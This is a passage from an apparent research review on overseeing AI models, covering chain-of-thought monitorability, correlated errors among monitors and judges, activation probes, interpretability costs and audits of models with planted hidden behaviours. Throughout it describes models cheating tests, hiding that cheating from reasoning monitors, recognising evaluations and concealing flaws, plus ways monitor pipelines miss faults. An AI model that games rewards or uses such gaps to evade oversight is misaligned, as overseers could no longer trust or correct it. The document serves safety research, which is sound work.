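In the earlier OpenAI study, the controllability of a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics, but in the later one, Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can increase controllability. The training tasks may explain the difference. A reward for correct mathematics gives a model no reason to keep following style instructions while it reasons, but a broader mixture of tasks might. OLMo's result therefore does not show that reinforcement learning generally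 protects monitorability.

Training on text written by other models can also raise controllability. Such text may include reasoning that someone has tidied up or made to fit a format, and a model that imitates it could learn to shape its own reasoning for a reader. Other researchers have fine-tuned open models on reasoning that obeyed formatting instructions and found that the models also got better at following kinds of instructions that were not in the training data. Developers now use a great deal of model-written text, so they could raise controllability without meaning to.

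A model's ability to control its reasoning could also go unnoticed. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning better than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the CoT-Control evaluation did not exist yet.

A model with a high controllability score may not be good at hiding a plan. Writing in lowercase only changes how words are spelled, while leaving out a motive requires a model to reason about the motive without writing it down. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) separates instructions to add something to the reasoning from instructions to suppress something, and treats the link between controllability and monitorability as an open question. It also describes earlier work in which researchers trained models on documents about monitoring. Skill at following some kinds of instruction, such as starting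 sentences with a set phrase, predicted which models then obscured their reasoning, but skill at changing the case of letters did not. An average score across all instructions could therefore obscure which skills predict this behavior.

### Penalising what a model writes

Lowering a model's reward when a monitor finds it planning to cheat can teach the model to stop mentioning the cheating. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task passes its tests 30% of the time and a cheat passes 90% of the time. The model earns a reward of 1 for passing and loses P if its reasoning mentions cheating.

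| Behaviour | Average reward | With P = 0.5 | With P = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 0.9 − P | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the penalty for open cheating is large enough, honest attempts get more reward than open cheating, but silent cheating gets the most reward at any penalty. The training may seem to work at first, because reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that the model already tries. If silent cheating is rare, the model may move from open cheating to honest attempts. With more training, it tries silent cheating often enough to learn that it gets more reward.

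OpenAI trained agents with a reward that included the output of a monitor that checked their reasoning. *CoT Monitoring* reports that light training of this kind produced more capable and better-behaved agents. With heavier training, the agents kept cheating and hid their intention from the monitor.

Google produced a similar result by accident. In a small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses what happened, in a passage that Cheng quotes:

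| Measure | Change during the run |
|---|---|
| Terms related to cheating in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions that are associated with cheating | Up 26% |
| Share of cheats that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone tracking only the first measure would have thought cheating had fallen by more than half. If the 26% rise in suspicious features reflects an equal rise in cheating, then for every 100 cheats at the start there were 126 at the end. Cheats the model didn't write about would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it did write about would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The language of cheating fell much further than that, so the model may also have become less explicit about the cheats it still mentioned.

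In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. The penalty on the text therefore probably caused the fall, although the comparison rests on two runs and neither went into a released model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. OpenAI has made a similar commitment for its most advanced reasoning models.

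Such a rule is hard to follow because training can put pressure on the text indirectly. A reward for short answers may compress the reasoning until a monitor can no longer follow it. Examples of polished reasoning can teach a model to leave out its doubts and false starts. If developers find cheating in the chain of thought and adjust the training until the model stops mentioning it, they are selecting for reasoning that leaves cheating out, even though no penalty appears in the code. They can safely use the text to find a flaw in the task, such as tests that a program can skip, and then fix the task so that the cheat no longer works.

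### Training for legibility

Other researchers have tried rewarding models for reasoning that a reader can check. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on grade-school maths problems in what they called a prover-verifier game. It had three roles:

- A helpful prover earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier.
- A sneaky prover earned a reward for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier.
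- A verifier, which was a much smaller model, learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

The researchers trained the verifier, then the provers, and repeated this for several rounds. They then asked people to check the solutions under time pressure. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately. When the researchers instead trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder for people to check.

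Training in the game made the model's solutions more legible, but it improved accuracy only about half as much as training for correct answers alone. People also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions, so training that makes good arguments clearer can also produce a model that is better at passing off bad ones. The game also requires a known correct answer to each problem, which a developer doesn't have when checking whether a model has a hidden motive.

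A newer method does without both the answer key and the verifier. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for containing information about what the model then does. They base the reward on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing helps to predict another. For a prompt x, reasoning c and output y, the gain in a single case is

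ln p(y | x, c) − ln p(y | x)

where the first term uses the probability of the output given both the prompt and the reasoning, and the second uses the prompt alone. If the reasoning raises the probability of the output from 0.1 to 0.8, the gain is ln 8, or about 2.1. If the reasoning is empty filler and the probability stays at 0.1, the gain is zero.

This reverses the incentive in the Gemini accident. Suppose a model writes "I'll fix the sorting function" and then produces code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. That reasoning makes the code less predictable, so it gets little reward, while reasoning that mentions the test cases would get more. The reward doesn't depend on whether the behaviour is good or bad, so making the reasoning sound innocent doesn't increase it.

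The researchers first tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become less informative for different reasons: one had learned to compress its reasoning, one had been trained against a monitor, and one had been given synthetic documents that changed how it reasoned. The method improved monitorability in all three, and it also helped with models that had not been degraded. Bakker and Anwar's summary, also called *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), reports that monitors and activation probes became better at predicting unsafe responses, and that the reasoning had more effect on the final answer.

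These results are encouraging, but informative reasoning is not always readable. A private code that perfectly predicted the output would receive as much reward as plain English, so developers would still need a separate check on the language. The reasoning could also describe exactly what the model is about to do without explaining why, which an auditor investigating deception often wants to know. The experiments also do not establish that the improvement would last through a long period of later reinforcement learning on hard tasks.

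Developers can also train a model to report its own misconduct in a separate statement, called a confession, after finishing a task. *Loss of Oversight* describes most such training as early-stage. Many of the experts interviewed for the paper thought that, with enough effort, these methods could become central to oversight as models have less need to write out their reasoning. They disagreed about whether a model that is forthcoming in training would stay so in use, because it might behave well only when it recognises that it is being trained.

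### The monitorability tax

A developer can also get more written reasoning without changing the training, by using a smaller model and letting it think for longer. If the smaller model can do less in a single pass, it has to write out more of its reasoning. The extra computing needed to match the larger model's answer quality is called the monitorability tax.

Running a model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Suppose a model with 200 billion parameters solves a problem with 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and a model with 50 billion needs 6,000 tokens to do equally well. The costs are

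- larger model: 2 × 200 billion × 1,000 = 4 × 10¹⁴ operations
- smaller model: 2 × 50 billion × 6,000 = 6 × 10¹⁴ operations

The tax in this hypothetical example is 50%. The user may also wait longer, since the model writes its tokens one at a time. A monitor also has six times as much text to read. However, the smaller model costs less to train.

The two OpenAI studies give some reason to think the trade would help. In the CoT-Control tests, smaller models had less control over their reasoning than larger ones, and longer reasoning reduced control further. Smaller models also tend to have higher perplexity, which is associated with weaker unwritten reasoning. But if most of the additional 5,000 tokens are repetition, the overseer pays for them and learns little.

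Accepting the tax doesn't make every task monitorable. Some problems are beyond the smaller model however long it reasons, and those are often the ones for which people most want a powerful system. A developer could use the smaller model only for work where an undetected plan would do the most damage. But if better pretraining lets next year's small model do as much without writing out its reasoning as this year's large one, the developer will have to choose a still smaller model to get the same amount of written reasoning, and the tax will rise.

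To judge whether the extra text is worthwhile, developers have to measure how much it helps a monitor. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that companies develop and publish such evaluations. It treats reading the reasoning as one of several layers of defence. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators: whether the language is natural, whether the text is faithful to the model's reasoning, how much misbehaviour a monitor detects, and how much better the monitor does with the reasoning than without it. The paper found that none of the disclosures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind covers all four. It also recommends that developers give outside researchers access to the chain of thought, since many companies show users only a summary.

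## Redundancy and independent checks

If a model's written reasoning becomes less informative, an overseer will need other ways to find faults. Redundancy in an AI system could mean adding a backup model or a monitor. A backup model keeps the service running if the main one breaks down. A monitor does none of the main model's work, but it can reveal that the work has gone wrong. Auditors mainly need monitors, and several monitors help only if they don't all miss the same faults.

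### Spare capacity can hide damage

Software engineers have used redundancy both to detect faults and to keep systems operating despite them. In N-version programming, separate teams write several programs from one specification, and a computer runs them side by side. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes how the Airbus A310 used two programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings. If their outputs stayed too far apart, the system disconnected and the crew relied on backup procedures. On Swedish railways, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. With only two programs, neither can outvote the other, so the pair can detect a fault but cannot keep operating despite it.

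With three programs, a majority vote lets the system keep working when one of them is wrong. Suppose each program is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. The vote fails only when at least two are wrong, which happens about 0.03% of the time. If one program breaks completely, the vote fails whenever either of the others is wrong, or about 2% of the time. The system is then less reliable than a single working program, but 98% of its answers are still right, so its users may not notice. The Mianus River bridge was in a similar state while it hung from one hanger. A log of disagreements would expose the broken program almost immediately.

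Idle backups can also fail unnoticed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Handbook Vol. 1*, a guide to assessing risk at power plants, notes that operators detect the failure of a continuously running part immediately. A standby pump can fail without anyone knowing until a test or an emergency.

### The beta-factor model

Suppose three checks each miss 10% of faults. If they are independent, a fault that gets past one check is no harder than usual for the next to find, so 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of faults get past all three. The system's miss rate is this low only if a single alarm is enough to start an investigation. If two of the three checks had to raise an alarm, the system would miss 2.8% of faults.

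A common-cause failure occurs when one cause disables several parts at once. Engineers can estimate its effect with the beta-factor model, which splits each part's probability of failure, Q, into two pieces:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

Here β is the share of failures with a common cause, which the model assumes will disable every part together. The rest are independent. For three checks, the probability that all of them miss a fault is therefore

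βQ + ((1 − β)Q)³

If Q is 10% and β is 30%, this comes to 0.03 + 0.07³, or about 3%, which is 30 times the figure for independent checks.

| Number of checks | Missed if β = 0 | Missed if β = 1% | Missed if β = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 3.0% |
| 10 | Almost none | 0.1% | 3.0% |

Even if a common cause accounts for only 1% of misses, it doubles the number of faults that get past three checks. If it accounts for 30%, the third check adds little, and adding more checks can't bring the share of faults that get past all of them below 3%. The model is crude because it leaves out causes that affect only some of the parts. Nuclear plants have mostly replaced it with more detailed models, but the NRC still considers it useful when data on common causes are scarce.

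Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, applied this reasoning to seven AI safety techniques and seven conditions that could make them fail. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these conditions. One is an unwillingness to pay for safety, since a company that cuts its safety budget may weaken every check. They argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails under different conditions from the others, even if it is less reliable. For example, if the first check misses 10% of faults, adding a second that also misses 10%, with β at 30%, leaves 3.5% undetected. Adding an independent check that misses 25% leaves only 2.5%.

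### Separately written programs

Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent.

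About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but some programmers checked for only one of these. Programmers at different universities made the same mistakes, and the researchers did not think the specification had caused them. They suggested that ordinary testing might remove the mistakes that one programmer makes but leave those that many people naturally make. If so, testing could make programs more reliable while increasing the proportion of their remaining faults that they share.

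In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the initial tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected. Many of the programs made the same mistake in geometry. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, they used the circle that passes through all three, which is much too large when the points are nearly in line.

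Majority voting still reduced the average number of failed tests from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one program accounted for more than half of the failures among single programs, and the other 47 averaged about 173. Most of the improvement therefore came from outvoting that program. The worst groups of three failed 419 tests because at least two of their members shared a fault.

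Writing more varied code does not make failures fully independent. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 224 programming problems to solve in five languages. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

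Independence is hardest to confirm in software that must be extremely reliable, which is also where it is most needed. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that such programs fail independently. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, both will fail together about once in 10 billion runs, so testing for independence directly would take tens of billions of runs.

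### Language models that make the same mistakes

Many monitors are themselves language models, so it matters whether different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Among 349 models tested mostly on ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

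Accurate models agree often simply because they are usually right, so researchers have to allow for that. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure of the form

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 82% of questions, with both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each answer. Across 130 models, similarity rose with capability, even though the researchers compared only models from different developers.

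Shared mistakes are especially a problem when one model judges another's answers, because the judge may accept a wrong answer that it would also have given. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others, and each judge gave higher scores to models that were more similar to it, even after controlling for the models' accuracy.

A panel of judges can therefore contain much less evidence than its size suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate the number of independent judges that a panel of n is worth as

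n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The table shows their results on 400 pairs of answers, where each judge had to pick the better one.

| Panel | Average accuracy | ρ | Independent judges it is worth | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
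| Those 3 and 3 Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models in the second row come from different companies, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding weaker open models doubled the independent evidence in the panel of six. The three leading models still had the most accurate vote, so a more independent panel is not always more accurate. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the panel of 11 beat those three by 71.3% to 68.0%.

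Unanimous agreement can mislead too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time. Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 people, and some items may be ambiguous, but the level of human disagreement on each item explained only a small part of the shortfall.

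These studies use questions with known answers, so they cannot give a value of β for monitors that look for hidden misbehaviour. They do show that using monitors from different companies is unlikely, on its own, to bring β close to zero.

### Why the errors coincide

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and suggests three explanations. Developers train their models on much of the same internet text, so the models learn the same misconceptions. They then use similar human feedback, which may reward similar habits. The models are also all transformers. A fourth possible cause is training one model on another's outputs, because it can learn the other model's mistakes too.

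Researchers have not established how much each cause contributes to shared errors. Kim and colleagues found more shared errors between models with the same developer or architecture, but *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found that a common pretraining lineage did not predict them. Hossain and colleagues trained three open models with reinforcement learning to test whether it made them err more alike, and the correlation between their errors fell slightly. A preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues suggests that using an architecture other than the transformer may not be enough to make errors more diverse.

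Knight and Leveson's idea about testing could also explain why better models share more of their mistakes. If developers all correct the errors that standard tests reveal, the remaining errors will tend to be ones the tests miss.

### Choosing different models

Labels such as "different company" don't reliably show that monitors are independent, so developers need to measure whether their monitors fail together. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers for this. Someone has to produce those answers without relying on the models under test, and an auditor looking for rare faults may have few real examples.

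*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) selected panels for measured diversity and compared them with equally capable ones. The diverse panels gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the improvement was biggest, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 1.2 fewer right ones. They left 5.5 more questions per 100 without a majority answer, which a person or another system would have to deal with.

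Running several models also costs more. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), N versions of a program cost about N times as much as one, though language models have made each version much cheaper. A developer pays to write a program once, but pays for a monitor every time it examines something.

Voting among diverse models can also overrule the few that are right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a vote among them was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. An overseer who investigates every dissent will catch more faults than one who follows the majority, but will also face more false alarms. If three independent monitors each wrongly flag 2% of harmless actions, together they will flag 5.9%. For a system that takes 10,000 harmless actions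 a day, that means about 590 needless investigations daily.

### Using different kinds of evidence

Different monitors can also examine a model's actions, its written reasoning, and its internal activations. A poor written explanation need not affect a probe on the activations, and a badly trained probe does not change the record of the model's actions.

Probes also need little extra computation, because the model has already produced the activations. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that simple probes recognised conversations with serious consequences about as well as medium-sized language models that read the text. On average, a probe scored a high-stakes conversation above an ordinary one more than 91% of the time. The paper left open whether activations reveal anything that the text does not. *Telling FIBS* (2026) partly answers that question, since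 its probes caught deception that models had not put into words. It also found that some commercial models used as text monitors refused to score certain steps, or their providers blocked the request.

Probes need access to the model's internals, which outside auditors often lack, and developers have to recheck the probes after each model update. Probes can also fail for the same reason as text monitors. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes probes that learn from labels written by a language model. If that model mislabels a type of misuse, the probe may learn the same error, and a text monitor built on a similar model may make it too.

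To save money, developers often use a cheap probe to choose which cases a more expensive monitor reviews. If both examine every case and each independently misses 10% of faults, together they miss 1%. If the expensive monitor reviews only the cases the probe flags, they catch a fault only when both detect it, so together they miss 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). The expensive monitor can correct the probe's false alarms but not its misses, so it should also review some cases selected another way, such as at random.

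Evidence that does not rely on a language model's judgement may be the most distinct. *Back to Basics* (2026) gave text monitors hints from a formal analysis, which corrected about 21% to 32% of each type of failure. But even with the hints, some monitors noticed the problem and then explained it away or still gave it a low score. So an auditor should see the formal result itself as well as the monitor's assessment of it.

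### Keeping some checks out of training

Training a model against one monitor can also weaken other monitors that rely on the same evidence. For example, a penalty on suspicious reasoning can affect every monitor that reads the reasoning, even if different companies made them. Developers can reduce this risk by using some checks only for audits and never in the model's reward, but they then lose a training signal that might have improved the model's behaviour.

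Leaving a check out of the reward is not enough if developers keep changing a model until it passes. Suppose such a check misses 10% of flawed models, and a team tries 20 flawed versions. If the results are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one version passes. The team should record how many versions it tried and keep another check that it has not used to choose between them. Each check needs its own test cases, and developers have to replace those cases after using the results to guide their work.

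## What inspectable designs cost in capability

Estimates of the interpretability tax range from a few per cent of training compute to a factor of 1,000, partly because the designs differ and partly because researchers use the term for different things. With a tax in this range, most developers of large language models would get better value from post-hoc tools, even though those tools have a mixed record. For many decisions based on tables of data, a simple model can be as accurate as a complex one, so the tax may be almost zero.

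### Five costs under one name

A developer who makes a model inspectable might face any of these costs:

- a higher loss after the same amount of training compute
- more training compute to reach the same loss
- more computing each time someone uses the model
- lower benchmark scores
- one-off work, such as labelling data or writing specialised software

The first two are the same cost measured in different ways. Loss usually falls with training compute C roughly as

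L = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

Here L∞ is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute a developer uses, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the reducible loss, and A and α are constants for a given kind of model. If a design multiplies the reducible loss by r, matching the ordinary model takes k times as much compute, where

k = r^(1/α)

| Rise in reducible loss | Extra compute if α = 0.15 | Extra compute if α = 0.05 |
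|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4 times | 2.7 times |
| 10% | 1.9 times | 6.7 times |
| 20% | 3.4 times | 38 times |

The formula assumes that both kinds of model have the same α. If they don't, the tax grows or shrinks with scale.

Papers usually report total loss, which makes the effect of an inspectable design look smaller because the total includes irreducible loss that no model can remove. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, sparse attention raised the loss of OLMo-7B, an open language model, from 2.25 to 2.29, or 1.8%. If 1.7 of that loss is irreducible, the reducible part rose from 0.55 to 0.59, or 7%. If reducible loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −α, offsetting that increase would take 1.6 times the compute at α = 0.15 and 4.1 times at α = 0.05. If only 1.2 is irreducible, the factors fall to 1.3 and 2.1.

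Irreducible loss is hard to estimate. Madsen and colleagues put it at 1.86 for their ordinary left-to-right models and 1.19 for the same models with named concepts. Both kinds predicted the same text, and a new architecture can't make the text itself more predictable, so at least one estimate is probably wrong.

Developers pay for training once, but for computing every time someone uses the model. Suppose an ordinary model costs 100 units to train and 300 to run over its lifetime. A design that needs eight times the training but runs at normal cost raises the total from 400 to 1,100. A design that trains at normal cost but needs 50% more computing per answer, like the smaller model that reasons for longer, raises it to 550. If people use the model ten times as much, the design with expensive training becomes the cheaper one, at 3,800 compared with 4,600.

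Labelling can take little compute compared with training. For each token, training a model takes about three times as many operations per parameter as running one. If the labelling model has a tenth as many parameters as the model in training and reads the same text once, it adds about 3% to the training compute. The developer can also reuse the labels. Madsen and colleagues labelled more than a trillion tokens for Steerling-8B, but did not count the compute for labelling in their equal-compute comparisons.

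### The ParityTransformer

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of how much capability an inspectable design loses. Its language model, the ParityTransformer, rewrites the input to every MLP as a short list of active features from a large fixed dictionary. The MLP receives only this list, so any feature that affects it must be on the list.

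A dictionary this large is normally slow because the chip has to fetch the features' directions from memory. The ParityTransformer calculates most directions from the feature's number, written in binary. For each channel, it counts the ones at certain places in the number and makes that entry of the direction positive if the count is even and negative if it is odd. In a simplified example with the number 1101, a channel that checks the first two places counts two ones and gets a positive entry, while a channel that checks the first and third counts one and gets a negative entry. The places are chosen so that any two directions are nearly at right angles. In the larger model, training took 3.15 times as long as in an ordinary dense model when the dictionary was stored, but only 1.22 times as long when directions were calculated.

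The larger model, with 1.3 billion parameters, needed 20 billion tokens to reach about the same loss as a dense model trained on 3 billion. That is 6.7 times as many tokens, and each took 1.22 times as long, so training took about 8 times as long overall. By the same calculation, training took about 14 times as long for a model with 205 million parameters, and about 19 times as long for a version of that model with a deeper dictionary, which matched the dense model's loss more closely.

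The choice of baseline probably makes the extra compute needed for the inspectable design look too small. The larger dense model was trained on only 2.3 tokens per parameter, while scaling studies commonly recommend about 20. A smaller dense model trained on more text could probably have reached the same loss with less compute.

In return, researchers needed fewer edits to change the ParityTransformer's answers on three well-studied tasks than to change a dense model's answers using sparse autoencoders. But the ParityTransformer's features were harder to describe, scoring 0.80 on an automated interpretability test, compared with 0.86 and 0.89 for two kinds of sparse autoencoder. Attention still reads the ordinary residual stream. Mack and colleagues tried adding a bottleneck before attention too, but found that it made the model less interpretable.

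### Comparing the designs

| Design | Type of cost | Reported amount | Scale tested | What an auditor can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing | Training compute | A few per cent | Under 1 billion parameters | Where the model stores one chosen subject |
| Sparse attention | Higher loss, plus further training | 0.02 on GPT-2, 0.04 on OLMo-7B | 7 billion parameters | Which earlier words each head uses |
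| Steerling-8B | Benchmark scores, plus labelling | About 10% below similar models | 8 billion parameters | The last step before each token's score |
| ParityTransformer | Training cost | 8 to 14 times | 1.3 billion parameters | The inputs to each MLP |
| Weight sparsity | Compute for training and use | 100 to 1,000 times | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Whole circuits for simple tasks |

These figures are not enough to rank the designs. Steerling-8B's 10% gap does not measure the effect of named concepts alone, because the models it was compared with differed in other ways too. Its loss of 2.72 is also not comparable to the ParityTransformer's 2.81, because the two models predicted different text and a diffusion model's figure is an estimated upper bound on its loss.

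The sparse-attention models started as pretrained networks, so their baseline is their own earlier version, and the reported compute excludes the original pretraining. The training passages were only 64 tokens long for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo, so the small rise in loss may not hold for long documents.

Mack and colleagues present their model as a practical middle ground between weight sparsity and post-hoc methods. It sacrifices much less capability than weight sparsity does, but an auditor can see less of how it works because the connections between features remain dense. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also found that sparse weights are easier to explain one at a time.

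### Rudin's argument for simple models

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Cynthia Rudin (2025) argues that for most tables of noisy data, very simple models, small enough to fit on an index card or a sheet of paper, predict about as well as complicated ones.

The argument starts from what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect in 2001: many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set contains every model f that is nearly as good as the best one:

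loss(f) ≤ best loss + ε

where ε is a small tolerance. Breiman believed that accurate models usually had to be complex. Rudin replies that noise makes the Rashomon set larger, because it blurs the differences between models, and that a large set probably includes simple models, because simple functions can approximate complicated ones.

For example, suppose that an outcome equals x² plus random noise with a variance of 1, and that x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true curve has a mean squared error of 1 and the straight line x − 1/6 has an error of 1.006, so telling them apart would take a lot of data. Without the noise, the errors would be 0 and 0.006, and the curve would clearly be better.

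In 2007, Rudin was working to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York from very noisy records, some about equipment from the 1880s. Complex methods predicted no better than logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the inputs. Power engineers could understand the simple model, and their comments helped the team correct the data and improve the predictions.

Rudin also points out that Breiman judged decision trees by the ones his own method produced, and that method chose each split by a rule of thumb. Modern computers can find much better small trees in seconds or minutes, and can sometimes list every good one. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) is recent work on making such lists efficiently. Researchers could make the same error with language models if they took a failed search for a simple model as proof that none exists.

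Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. Methods designed to produce sparse models took significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax". They did not test black-box models, so their results cannot show how much accuracy interpretable methods give up. They describe an earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

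### Why language may be different

Rudin classes vision and language as non-noisy problems, in which the input determines the answer. Rudin accepts that complex networks dominate these problems and does not extend the argument to language. The non-noisy description fits some language tasks better than others. For example, it fits programming, where code either passes its tests or fails them, better than predicting the next word of a story, which is uncertain.

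The tolerance ε also shrinks as the amount of data grows, so fewer simple models fall within it. In a table with a few hundred rows, noise would hide the difference between errors of 1 and 1.006. With trillions of tokens, a developer can detect much smaller differences and has a commercial reason to pursue them.

Even a large Rashomon set would not guarantee a readable language model. Training the same network from different random starts gives many models with similar losses, and all of them could be equally complicated. Madsen and colleagues use the Rashomon effect to argue only that, since training could have produced any of these models, developers can add constraints that favour one built around named concepts.

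Gao and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledge that some skills may have no short description. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) measures an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity). There are fewer than 2^(k+1) programs of at most k bits, so fewer than 2^(k+1) behaviours can have complete explanations that short.

If a model stores the birth dates of a million people, and the dates are spread randomly over a century, each date takes about 15 bits. A complete description of the model therefore needs at least 15 million bits, or nearly two megabytes, whatever its architecture. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) concludes that if explanations have to be short, developers must give up either some performance or complete faithfulness. It recommends looking for useful explanations that are not completely faithful.

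This limit applies to both built-in and post-hoc explanations, but an auditor seldom needs a complete explanation. The procedure for looking up a birth date could be short even though the list of dates is long. Recognising sarcasm may be harder to break into parts, because it could depend on thousands of small cues. A design that allowed only a few simple rules would probably recognise sarcasm less accurately.

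### What post-hoc tools have found

Post-hoc tools leave the model's capability unchanged and mainly require auditors' time and computing. In one of their best-known successes, Anthropic used them to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. As *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts, researchers subtracted a direction in the activations associated with this recognition, and the rate rose to about 8%. Changing activations can disturb a model in other ways, so the rate in ordinary use may not be 8%, but the increase showed that the original result could not be trusted.

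Controlled tests have been less encouraging. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and not to confess to it. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which needs no access to the model's internals, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text outside the chat format.

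Tools that read or changed the activations helped less. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average in one group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but made almost no difference in models trained on examples of the behaviour. Sparse autoencoders added little anywhere, and steering the model towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce relevant evidence without helping the agent. The agent sometimes used the tool too little, could not separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into the right guess. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, so a stronger one might do better with the same tools.

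An audit's success also depends on how researchers make the test models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models for clinical use and measured how readily each model talked about its bias. An auditor conversing with the models tended to find the bias more often in those that talked about it more readily (correlation 0.79). A high score on such a test may therefore reflect the models' readiness to discuss their flaws. A model that had learned to hide a flaw could be much harder to audit.

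### The case for pragmatic interpretability

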